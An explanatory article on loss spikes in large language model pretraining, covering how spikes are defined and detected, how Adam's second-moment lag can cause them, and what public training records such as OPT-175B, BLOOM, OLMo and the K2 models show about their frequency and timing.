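# Loss Spikes and Instability in Public Language Model Pretraining Records

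## What a loss spike is and which training records are public

A loss spike is a sudden rise in a neural network's training loss to well above its recent level. Spikes are common in the pretraining of large language models, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Many fade within a few steps. Others last for hundreds of steps or leave the loss higher than before, and some end in divergence, where the loss rises and the run does not recover without intervention. Huang, Zhu and colleagues describe spikes in the loss and the gradient as a main source of training instability. They note that repair is expensive and often requires going back to a saved copy of the model.

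Most developers do not publish records of loss spikes. The public records include those for Meta's OPT-175B, BigScience's BLOOM, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, LLM360's K2 models, the small PolyPythias models and the open-development project Marin. Their logs, notes and checkpoints let outsiders study what causes a spike, which remedies work, and whether a spike changes what the model learns.

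### What the curve plots

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the number of tokens predicted. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 0.41 on the right token, and a loss of 5.4 to less than 0.005. Those losses are the bottom and top of a real spike in the largest model that *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes, which has 375 billion parameters. Guessing evenly across that model's 250,624-token vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.4,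 so even at the top of the spike the model did far better than blind guessing.

In each training step, the program draws a new batch of text and computes the model's loss on it. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. The optimizer uses the gradient to adjust all the weights. A batch contains about 2 million tokens in PolyPythias and 33.5 million in the biggest K2-Horizon model.

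Each point on the training curve therefore depends on the text in that batch as well as on the model. When the K2-Horizon team changed the data mixture of its largest model partway through training, the average loss went from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the old phase to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the new one. The team also reset the optimizer then, but warns against comparing the two levels directly because the data differ. A curve that averages several datasets can also hide whether a spike occurred on all of them. IDEFICS-80B, an openly released model that handles images and text, learned from two datasets at once. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) shows the loss on each, and some spikes appear in only one of the two curves while others appear in both.

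### Gradient norm, clipping, learning rate and checkpoints

The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient at one step, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Projects log it next to the loss because the two often jump together. The personal research note *Research on Loss Spikes* reports that jumps in the gradient norm frequently came before jumps in the loss in the OLMo 2 runs.

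Gradient clipping puts a ceiling on that norm. If $g$ is the gradient and $c$ the ceiling, the optimizer receives

$$g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Clipping leaves a gradient unchanged if its norm is below the ceiling. If the norm is 20 and the ceiling is 1, clipping shrinks the gradient to a twentieth of its size and keeps its direction. K2-Horizon and the older K2-65B, documented in *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), both use a ceiling of 1.0. Clipping is rare in a healthy run. In the largest K2-Horizon model, it affected about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. Published gradient norms can be values from before or after clipping. A norm logged after clipping never exceeds the ceiling, so it hides the large gradients that are of interest here. The norms discussed here are from before clipping unless stated otherwise.

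The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each step, and it follows a schedule. Nearly every large run begins with warmup, when the rate climbs from close to zero to its peak, because early gradients are erratic and the optimizer has little gradient history to work from. Schedules differ after warmup. K2-65B warmed up over 2,000 steps, then lowered the rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. The largest K2-Horizon model started at one ten-thousandth of its peak rate, reached the peak after 4,500 steps, and held it for the rest of the phase. A run that holds its peak rate is still taking full-sized steps late in training.

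A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer's internal state, so that training can resume from it. Resuming from the latest checkpoint is called a restart, and resuming from an earlier one is called a rollback. In a rollback, the steps already trained past the earlier checkpoint become an erased branch, a stretch of training that does not lead to the final model. Storage limits how many checkpoints teams keep. Each K2-65B checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes, and the team had uploaded 120 of the 360 it saved in the main stage when it published its report. K2-Horizon saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but generally kept only those from every 5,000th step for the long term.

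### The Adam update

The optimizer in these runs is Adam, or its close variant AdamW. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. For every weight it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. Each step moves both averages part of the way toward the newest value:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

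Both start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

It then moves the weight:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

In these formulas $g_t$ is the gradient after any clipping and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. The first average, $m$, sets the direction of the step. Averaging smooths out the noise of single batches, and $\beta_1$ controls how much of the past the average retains. The second average, $v$, called the second moment, tracks how large each weight's gradients have been lately, and $\beta_2$ controls how much of the past it retains. Dividing by the square root of $v$ gives weights with small gradients and weights with large ones steps of similar length. K2-65B and K2-Horizon both use $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 =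 0.95$, which correspond to averaging over roughly the last ten and twenty steps. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the result of the division from becoming too large when $v$ is close to zero, and otherwise has little effect. AdamW adds weight decay, a slight pull of each weight toward zero at every step.

If every gradient in the run were ten times larger, $m$ and the square root of $v$ would both grow tenfold, and apart from the effect of $\epsilon$ the weights would move exactly as before. A gradient is therefore dangerous under Adam when it is large relative to recent gradients. Clipping helps mainly by keeping one outsized gradient from dominating both averages.

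### Four patterns on the loss curve

A narrow spike ends within a few steps, and the height of a spike is a poor guide to the harm it does. One spike in the largest K2-Horizon model lasted a single step, at a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89, and training continued unaffected. A 13-billion-parameter trial run before BLOOM had a series of spikes that recovered quickly, though Bekman and Foreman note that some were huge.

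Duration is a better sign of whether a spike does damage. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling language models, narrow spikes had little effect on performance, while wide ones, which stay high for many steps, could push benchmark results close to chance. Liu and colleagues saw the same difference in K2-65B. They call the harmless spikes benign and the destructive ones malignant, and some malignant spikes lasted more than 100 steps. They explain the difference by how gradient clipping works. Spikes usually come with large gradient norms, so clipping can keep the updates small, but some steps in a long spike have small norms, and clipping leaves those gradients unchanged. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on observations of a single run with two major incidents, and no experiment in the paper isolates the cause.

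A wide spike, one that lasts many steps, is not always a disaster. BLOOM's loss curve has one spike, which took 200 steps to recover, and Bekman and Foreman still call the run "almost perfect". IDEFICS-80B also had a spike that recovered slowly. In the K2-Horizon spike that peaked at 5.4, the loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still above its baseline when the branch ended, 433 steps after the onset. It is unknown whether the loss would have recovered if the run had been left alone.

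In the third pattern, the loss comes back down but settles above its old level. Bekman and Foreman give examples from IDEFICS-80B and a 104-billion-parameter trial for BLOOM. In the 104B trial, the loss spiked, began to recover, stalled, and then started to diverge. During a live run, this pattern looks just like a slow recovery until enough steps have passed, and waiting uses compute.

In the fourth pattern, the loss stops falling and drifts upward without a spike, so an alarm that detects only sudden jumps will miss it. This happened in several of the 104B attempts, where each restart made a little progress before the model diverged again. Victor Sanh describes a similar sequence of decrease, plateau and divergence in a lecture on the mistakes made in training IDEFICS.

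These names describe the shape of the loss curve without identifying the cause. Bekman and Foreman admit that the "understanding" in their title is mostly pattern recognition plus educated guesses. They suspect bad stretches of data, but say the batch just before a spike usually looks ordinary because the trouble often starts many steps earlier. *Every FLOP Counts* instead attributes spikes to specific interactions between the data and the state of the optimizer. On either account, the cause may not be visible at the step where the loss jumps.

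### Spikes and stages of training

Some sudden changes in the loss have nothing to do with instability. Bekman and Foreman show a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained from scratch with a tiny batch, whose loss fell from 4 to 2.5 in about 60 steps after a long period of slow progress. Researchers who study how abilities develop look for such moments with stage detectors, which divide a run into developmental stages using its loss, weights, internal representations or behaviour. This narrows thousands of steps down to a few places worth examining. *Loss in the Crowd* observes that visible breaks in a loss curve attract attention as conceptual breakthroughs, and a spike has two such breaks, one up and one down. A detector could wrongly mark the recovery as a new ability, or split one stage in two because a spike interrupted it. But filtering out every spike might remove some that really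 change the model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small models from many random seeds, and in the two runs with spikes their weight-based detector showed a return to an earlier state. Those two runs also had unusually poor final scores, so the detector may have found real damage.

### What the projects released

Four kinds of material help in studying loss spikes, and few projects offer all of them. Written notes explain why a team intervened. Logs with a value for every step let outsiders count spikes independently. Ordinary checkpoints show the model before and after a spike, but a four-step spike will nearly always fall between two checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. Examining the weights during a spike requires the fourth kind, checkpoints saved specifically to capture it.

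Among the public training records, OPT-175B's has the strongest notes. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the full logbook of day-to-day training. While BLOOM was still training, BigScience (2022) pointed the public to a log of its training metrics and to intermediate checkpoints. The chronicles of the failed trial before BLOOM are also public. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists the model in that trial as 108B, while other accounts give its size as 104B. OLMo and Marin publish training metrics alongside their reports.

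LLM360 went furthest in publishing training records with K2-65B. Liu and colleagues continued training after each of the two major spikes and published the resulting checkpoints separately. According to the model card *K2 Spike 2*, each of these checkpoints has a matching one from the normal run, so the two can be compared directly. The K2 Team (2025) announced the release of the successor model's full training history in *K2-V2*. K2-Horizon comes with logs of 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints across six models.

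In the table, a dash means that no such release has come to light.

| Record | Year | Size | Notes | Step-level logs | Ordinary checkpoints | Checkpoints from inside a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175B | Daily logbook | — | Final weights, on request | — |
| BLOOM 104B trial | 2021 | 104B | Chronicles | Loss plots | — | — |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176B | Chronicles | Yes | Yes | — |
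| OLMo family | 2024–25 | 1B–32B | Reports | Yes | Yes | — |
| LLM360 K2-65B | 2024 | 65B | Report and incident notes | Yes | 140 | Yes, for two spikes |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70B | Report | Announced | Announced | — |
| K2-Horizon | 2026 | 0.9B–375B | Report | Yes | 380 | — |
| PolyPythias | 2025 | 14M–410M | Paper | Yes | 154 per run | Only if a regular save fell in one |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | 32B | Retrospective | Yes | — | — |

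## How spikes are detected and counted in a training log

Counting spikes by eye on a loss curve is unreliable because a pretraining run can last more than a million steps, and a plot has to leave out or smooth some of the data. One graph in *K2-Horizon* compares four models using every 100th step, so a spike that lasts four steps has a one in 25 chance of appearing on it. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) scored their runs with a formula because fast spikes are hard to see with ordinary graphing tools.

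A formula for detecting spikes has to estimate the normal loss at each point in the run and how much the loss usually fluctuates. Both estimates come from recent steps, which may also contain spikes.

### The spike score and the local z-score

The OLMo 2 spike score is the percentage of values that lie at least seven standard deviations from a rolling average of the last 1,000 values:

$$S = \frac{100}{T}\;\#\{\,t : |y_t - \mu_t| \ge 7\,\sigma_t\,\}$$

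In this formula, $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, $\mu_t$ is the rolling average, $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation (taken here over the same 1,000 values), and $T$ is the number of values. The formula works for any logged quantity, and Walsh and colleagues also apply it to the gradient norm. In one of their tests, a new way of setting the starting weights lowered the gradient norm's score from 0.40 to 0.03, or from 40 steps in 10,000 to 3.

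The score is a share of steps, so it depends on both how often spikes happen and how long they last. Over 100,000 steps, a score of 1 could come from a thousand one-step spikes or a hundred ten-step spikes. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) separates the two by reporting both the share of steps above a threshold and the average length of an unbroken stretch above it.

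*K2-V2* uses medians instead. Its local z-score is

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,D_t}, \qquad D_t = \operatorname{median}\{\,|y_s - m_s| : s \in W(t)\,\}$$

where $m_t$ is the median loss over a trailing window $W(t)$ that covers about 1% of the run. That is roughly 12,500 steps for K2-V2. $D_t$ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between the loss and its rolling median. The formula compares each past loss with the rolling median at its own step, so the general decline of the loss does not count as fluctuation. For normally distributed noise, multiplying $D_t$ by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so $z$ also counts standard deviations. The K2 team flags a spike wherever $z$ exceeds 5. With perfectly normal noise, chance alone would produce such a value about once in every three runs of 1.1 million steps.

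"Spike score" has no fixed meaning, so scores from *MXNorm* (2026) and OLMo 2 are not comparable. *MXNorm*, which tests a way to normalize values inside a model with less computation, uses the term for a sum over the whole run. Each step adds the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest loss in an eight-step window by more than three standard deviations. Higher spikes therefore add more. But once a spike has stayed level for eight steps, the lowest recent loss is as high as the spike, and further steps at that level add nothing.

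### How one spike can hide the next

A large spike raises the standard deviation of its window, which makes later spikes look smaller. Statisticians call this masking. For example, suppose the loss fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.012, about the noise level in the largest K2-Horizon model, and both measures use a window of 1,000 steps. In a quiet stretch, a jump of 0.5 scores about 42 on either measure.

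Now suppose that twenty of the 1,000 steps belong to an earlier spike, each with a loss 1.0 above the baseline. They raise the mean by 0.02 and the standard deviation to

$$\sqrt{0.012^2 + 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 1.0^2} \approx 0.14$$

The same jump of 0.5 is now (0.5 − 0.02) / 0.14, or about 3.4, standard deviations above the mean, so the OLMo 2 rule misses it. The rule stays less sensitive until the earlier spike has dropped out of the window. The jump's local z-score is still about 41, because twenty extreme values among 1,000 barely move a median.

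A long spike can also mask its own later steps. If a fraction $p$ of the window is already at the spike's height, and ordinary noise is negligible, the next step at that height lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean, however high the spike is. This equals 7 at $p = 0.02$, so a flat-topped spike stops adding to the OLMo 2 score after about twenty steps, even if it lasts for hundreds. This is a serious weakness because wide spikes are the ones that tend to do damage. The median-based measure keeps working until the spike fills about half of its window.

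Neither measure is suited to slow divergence. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained two 404-million-parameter models whose losses matched for most of training, until the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving and its loss climbed without recovering. A rolling baseline rises with the loss. If the loss rises steadily by 0.5 over 50,000 steps, it stays only about 0.005 above the median of the last 1,000 steps, less than half the noise in the example above. Detecting this kind of failure requires comparing the loss with a much older baseline or with another run.

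### From flagged steps to episodes

A spike that lasts thirty steps can set off the detector thirty times. *K2-Horizon* therefore groups the steps into episodes. An episode begins when $z$ rises above 5 and ends when $z$ has stayed below 2 for three consecutive steps.

The gap between the two thresholds keeps a fluctuating spike from being counted more than once. If $z$ takes the values 8, 4, 6, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, two steps exceed 5, but the rule counts one episode because $z$ stays below 2 for three consecutive steps only at the end. With 5 as the only threshold, the dip to 4 would result in a count of two episodes.

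Spike counts are hard to interpret without a rule for grouping nearby spikes into episodes. *CAST* (2026) compares methods for limiting gradients and counts a spike at every step where the gradient norm exceeds twice the median of the previous 100 steps. One method had 422 spikes in 4,500 steps, which could mean hundreds of separate events or a few long ones. The ranking of methods also depends on the statistic used, since the largest gradient norm, 918.79, came from a different method with only 75 spikes.

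### Spike counts in the K2-Horizon runs

The K2-Horizon team applied its detector to the pretraining runs of all six models, using the loss at every logged step. The two phases of the largest model, the 375B flagship, are listed separately because each had its own data mixture and step count. The rates are calculated from the published counts. The timing column includes both accepted and erased episodes.

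| Run | Steps | Accepted episodes | Accepted per 100,000 steps | Erased episodes | Erased share | In first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 11 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 20 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 37 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 9 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 |
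| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 40 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 30 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 |

The accepted trajectories contain 977 episodes. The erased branches contain another 339, nearly all from the 7B model and the flagship.

The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models saw the same batch at every step, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and weight decay. On their accepted trajectories, the 3.7B model had 225 episodes and the 36B-A4B model had 30. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and had 403 and 100 episodes respectively. Some batches may still trigger spikes, but the text alone cannot explain these differences. The models in each pair differ in size and design, and the 32B model also used half the 7B model's peak learning rate.

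Model size does not explain the counts either. In experiments by Walsh and colleagues, larger models spiked more often, but in the K2-Horizon runs, the 32B model had a quarter as many accepted episodes as the 7B. Both findings can hold, because the larger K2-Horizon models generally had lower learning rates, which may have offset an effect of size.

Which run has the higher spike rate also depends on whether episodes are counted per step or per token. The flagship's first phase had slightly more accepted episodes per step than the 7B run, but each of its steps covered more text, so it had fewer per trillion tokens, about 12 compared with about 18.

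Most of the flagship's spikes were short, and half of its phase 1 episodes lasted four steps or fewer. The median episode in that phase peaked at a $z$ of about 17, which is a rise of about 0.2 in the loss at a noise level of 0.012. The largest peaked at a $z$ of about 950. A log that recorded only every tenth step would miss most of the four-step spikes.

Counts are also a poor measure of severity. During mid-training, the stage after pretraining in which the team moved the flagship to longer texts and more selective data, the accepted trajectory had 12 episodes in 57,000 steps, or about 21 per 100,000. That is not far below the 30 in phase 2, but only two of the episodes peaked above 10. The other ten peaked between 5.0 and 5.8, and seven of those fell in a single stage of 3,500 steps. If the detector's window is 1% of the stage's length, it covers only 35 steps there, too few to estimate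 the noise reliably. Some of these marginal episodes may be ordinary fluctuation.

### Episodes on erased branches

The checkpoints of a finished model lie on its accepted trajectory, so anyone who looks for spikes there misses the many that happened on branches the training team later abandoned. In the flagship's first phase, 184 of 267 episodes (69%) happened on such branches. The share was 35% in the second phase and 59% over both phases.

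Including the erased episodes changes the comparison between runs. Judged by accepted episodes alone, the flagship's phase 1 was about as unstable as the 7B run, with 40 and 37 episodes per 100,000 steps of the final trajectory. With the erased episodes included, the rates are about 127 and 46. The drop between the flagship's two phases is also larger with them included, from about 127 to 45 rather than from 40 to 30.

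Teams are most likely to abandon a branch when its spike is wide, so rollbacks tend to remove wide spikes. For example, the flagship's loss rose to 5.4 on a branch that the team later abandoned. The run then resumed from about 2,500 steps before the branch ended and passed through the same steps without a spike. The published distributions of spike duration and peak height cover only the accepted trajectory, so they omit this spike, and the spikes they include are probably milder than the full set.

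Erased episodes are counted separately for each replay of the same steps, so one persistent fault can produce many episodes, as happened near step 199,500 of phase 1. The 184 erased episodes are therefore 184 failures that probably have far fewer separate causes. *K2-V2* also filters out abandoned branches whose loss did not clearly depart from the accepted trajectory before they ended. Both projects score erased branches against the medians and noise of the accepted trajectory, so that all branches are held to the same standard and a failing branch can't raise its own baseline.

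### When spikes occur

The vast majority of spikes in K2-V2 fell in the first 40% of training, and they were especially frequent in the first 20%. The report's summary box puts the concentration in the first 30%, and neither passage gives an exact share. The early concentration was weaker in the six K2-Horizon training chains that held a constant learning rate after warmup (counting the flagship's phases separately), where between 43% and 67% of episodes fell in the first 40%. An even spread would put 40% of episodes there, so the 7B model's 43% shows almost no concentration. The 67% comes from the 36B-A4B model, which had only 33 episodes.

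The 0.9B model is the exception, with 91% of its episodes in the first 40% of training. It is also the only K2-Horizon model whose learning rate fell along a cosine curve during pretraining, as K2-V2's did. The K2-Horizon team suggests that a falling learning rate suppresses late spikes and a constant one lets them continue.

Other experiments show that the learning rate can affect spikes. Chen and colleagues deliberately use high learning rates to reproduce instability in small models. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), which describes models trained on chemical data, a much lower learning rate prevented spikes, but learning slowed and the final loss was higher. These results make it plausible that the learning rate explains the difference in timing between K2-V2 and K2-Horizon, though the evidence for that is weaker.

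The 0.9B model differs from the other K2-Horizon models in much more than its schedule. Compared with the 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B-A4B models, it had:

- less than half the batch size (8.4 million tokens, against 19.9 million)
- less than a quarter of the training text (5 trillion tokens, against 22 trillion)
- stronger weight decay (0.10, against 0.06)
- a vocabulary about a quarter as large

The comparison with K2-V2 is also imperfect, because K2-V2 is a larger dense model than any in K2-Horizon and was trained mostly on natural text, whereas K2-Horizon used about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The timing figure for the flagship's second phase is harder to interpret because that phase began with new data, an empty optimizer state and a second warmup, any of which could have caused early spikes.

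In the 0.9B run, the spike rate fell much more than the learning rate. About 61 of the run's 67 episodes came in the first 240,000 steps and about 6 in the remaining 360,000, a roughly fifteenfold drop. Over the same two periods, the cosine schedule lowered the average learning rate from about 89% of its peak to about 32%, a factor of less than three. A threshold effect could explain how a moderate cut in the learning rate led to a steep drop in spikes. But the model had also trained for longer by the second period, and the two effects can't be separated using one run's record.

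A direct test of the learning-rate explanation would be to train the same model twice on identical batches, changing only the schedule, and count the spikes in each run. The K2-V2 team compared schedules on a 257-million-parameter pilot model but reported validation losses and no spike counts. Until someone runs the direct test, the explanation remains a hypothesis, and *K2-Horizon* presents it as one.

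### The gradient norm as a warning sign

Walsh and colleagues found that jumps in the gradient norm often preceded their loss spikes, but they don't report how long before. If the warning came early enough, a team could save a checkpoint or lower the learning rate in time. They also found that these jumps were more common than loss spikes, so an alarm based on them would often be false.

The K2-Horizon team tested the idea on the flagship with a statistical model that estimated the chance of a spike beginning at a given step from the gradient norm over the preceding steps. The model controlled for the number of recent spikes and the time since the last spike or restart. Only the norm in the last ten steps clearly predicted a spike, and the norm from 11 to 100 steps before added nothing measurable. The odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2 for each standard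 deviation increase in the logarithm of the norm over the last ten steps.

The factor of 1.9 applies to a low base rate, about one accepted episode per 2,500 steps in phase 1. An elevation of one standard deviation raises the chance to about one in 1,300 per step, and two standard deviations raise it to about one in 700. An operator who reacted to every such elevation would nearly always be responding to a false alarm. The team also hesitates to call the signal a warning, because a rise so close to the onset may already be part of the spike.

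A gradient norm signal that comes too late to forecast a spike can still be useful, because the training program computes the norm before it updates the weights. *ZClip* (2025) keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the norm, computes a z-score at each step, and shrinks the gradient before the update if the score is too high. The limit adapts to the run, which matters because the typical norm can drift. In K2-V2, it rose until about halfway through training and then fell.

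Better early warning may require a different quantity. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) measured the curvature of the loss along the gradient, after accounting for Adam's rescaling. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, all seven loss spikes matched sustained periods when this curvature was above a threshold set by the learning rate. Noise from random batches still made precise prediction difficult. Whether spikes in large pretraining runs come from crossing such a threshold is listed as an open problem in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026).

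## How the Adam optimizer produces spikes

Adam divides each update by the square root of the second moment, which keeps steps at a reasonable length as long as the current gradient is similar in size to past ones. When the gradients in one layer suddenly grow, the second moment still mostly reflects the old, small ones, so the division no longer shrinks the update enough and the layer's weights overshoot. The loss rises, and the next gradients may be larger still.

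This lag explains some loss spikes well but others poorly, including many in recent language models, whose developers chose settings that keep the lag short.

### The lag in numbers

Take a single weight whose gradient has been 1 for a long time. Both of Adam's running averages equal 1, so the weight moves by exactly the learning rate at each step. Now suppose the gradient jumps to 10 and stays there. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the averages after $k$ steps are

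$$m_k = 10 - 9 \times 0.9^k, \qquad v_k = 100 - 99\,\beta_2^k$$

After ten steps, $m$ has reached $10 - 9 \times 0.349 = 6.86$. If $\beta_2 = 0.999$, then $v = 100 - 99 \times 0.99004 = 1.99$, and the update is $6.86/\sqrt{1.99}$, or about 4.9 times its normal size. If $\beta_2 = 0.95$, then $v = 100 - 99 \times 0.599 = 40.7$, and the update is only about 1.1 times its normal size.

| Steps since the jump | $m$ | $\sqrt{v}$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | Update, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\sqrt{v}$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | Update, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
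|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 2.44 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 4.69 | 1.22 | 3.83 | 4.84 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 6.86 | 1.41 | 4.87 | 6.38 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 8.91 | 1.72 | 5.18 | 8.03 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.23 | 3.10 | 9.97 | 1.00 |

The problem arises because the first average adjusts to the jump faster than the second. The first covers roughly ten steps, while the second covers roughly a thousand at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. With that setting, the weight moves as far in the first ten steps after the jump as it would in 37 normal steps. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it moves slightly less than it would in ten normal steps.

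There is also a ceiling on how far the lag can go. Once the corrections for Adam's zero start have faded, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any sequence of gradients,

$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}} \le \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about 7.3 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 1.17 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$. At the lower $\beta_2$, no gradient, however large, can move a weight much further than the learning rate in one step.

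Setting $\beta_2 = 0.95$ is still not safe. Real gradients change sign from batch to batch and partly cancel in $m$, so ordinary updates are well below the learning rate, typically about 0.23 times the learning rate for pure noise. If a layer's gradients start to keep the same sign from step to step, its updates can still grow four- or fivefold.

Lowering $\beta_2$ protects against a lasting change in the gradients, but it also makes the denominator noisier, so Adam overreacts to a single odd batch. Suppose the gradient is 10 for one step and then returns to 1. Twenty steps later, the update is still a third below normal at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, but within 6% of normal at 0.999.

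### Evidence that the lag causes spikes

The most direct evidence comes from CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) found more spikes with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 removed the spikes, but lowering it too far slowed learning. These runs used no gradient clipping, and the spikes appeared despite a warmup that lasted 5,000 of the 20,000 steps.

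To measure the lag, they compared the squared gradients in one weight matrix with Adam's running average of them:

$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{g_t^2}{v_t}\right)}$$

The result is close to 1 when the average is up to date. In the worked example, one step after the jump, it would be 9.5 with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and 4.1 with $\beta_2 = 0.95$.

Wortsman and colleagues looked for values of at least 2.3 in the layer that turns image patches into vectors. In their largest model, 14 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after such a value, as did 13 of 15 in the next largest. (Their main text gives a total of 28 out of 30, but these counts add up to 27.) The researchers estimated that a loss spike had about a 1% probability of falling in that window by chance. When they repeated the test on an attention layer in the middle of the largest model, none of the spikes followed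 a high value.

This is good evidence that the lag precedes spikes in that layer, and the experiments with $\beta_2$ make it likely that the lag causes them. The measure is less impressive as an alarm, because the largest model had 76 high values for its 15 loss spikes, so most of the warnings would have been false. The researchers also chose both detection thresholds by checking that the results looked right on the curves.

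Evidence from language models is less direct. In *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, Li, Zhang and He (2021) trained GPT-2 models with 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, using $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and clipping the gradient norm at 1.0. They counted the steps at which the loss was more than 20% above its lowest earlier value. With a batch of 512 sequences, the larger model had 114 such steps out of 300,000. With eight times the batch size and four times the learning rate, it had 1,381 out of 37,500, and the loss reached as much as 5.65 times its earlier minimum.

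In the least stable run, the square root of Adam's second moment rose when the loss spiked, especially in its largest entries. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that extreme gradient variance destabilizes training. But the second moment has to rise after gradients grow for any reason, so the correlation cannot show which came first. According to the lag account, the rise in the second moment eventually ends the spike.

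Long sequences early in training contributed to the extreme values, so the remedy was to train on short sequences first and lengthen them gradually. This reduced the number of high-loss steps from 1,381 to zero in the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the large batch. The choice of training text can therefore prevent spikes without any change to Adam, but this result does not establish whether the second moment was lagging in the unstable runs.

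### Layers that almost stop learning

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, describe spikes in training runs that already used $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Their language models had 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. The two smallest models had no explosive spikes, and the 65B model had moderate ones. The 546B model had many, and the loss recovered from most of them within about a dozen steps.

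Their explanation starts with $\epsilon$, the small constant in Adam's denominator, which was $10^{-8}$ in all four runs. In the early layers of a large model, gradients can shrink far below that value. $\epsilon$ then dominates the denominator, and the layer's weights barely change. Because of this, and because a large batch averages out most of the noise, the layer's gradients become nearly the same from one step to the next. The rest of the model keeps learning. Eventually a batch produces a gradient well above $\epsilon$ in the stalled layer, and the layer suddenly takes full-sized steps.

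For example, with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ gives an update of $10^{-10}/(10^{-10} + 10^{-8})$, about 0.01 times the learning rate. If the next gradient is $10^{-6}$, then at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ the averages become $m \approx 1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ and $\sqrt{v} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The update is now 0.43 times the learning rate, a 43-fold increase in one step. A short averaging window for $v$ does not prevent this, because the increase comes from $\sqrt{v}$ growing from well below $\epsilon$ to well above it.

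Molybog and colleagues support the theory by measuring $m/\sqrt{v}$ across the weights of a layer. In healthy training, the distribution had a single peak around zero. When the loss stalled or diverged, some layers had two peaks, one positive and one negative, as the theory predicts for gradients that agree over time. They found no layers with two peaks in the 7B and 30B models. In the 546B model, the gradient norms of the early layers jumped one step before the loss did.

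The sequence fits the data well, but the argument for why the resulting steps lead to divergence is weaker. When gradients agree over time, Adam's update keeps only the sign of each weight's gradient. Molybog and colleagues claim that a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the vector of its signs, so such an update would do little to lower the loss. This is wrong for normally distributed entries, where the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is about 0.8, so they point in broadly the same direction. The claim would hold only if gradients were concentrated in a small fraction of the weights.

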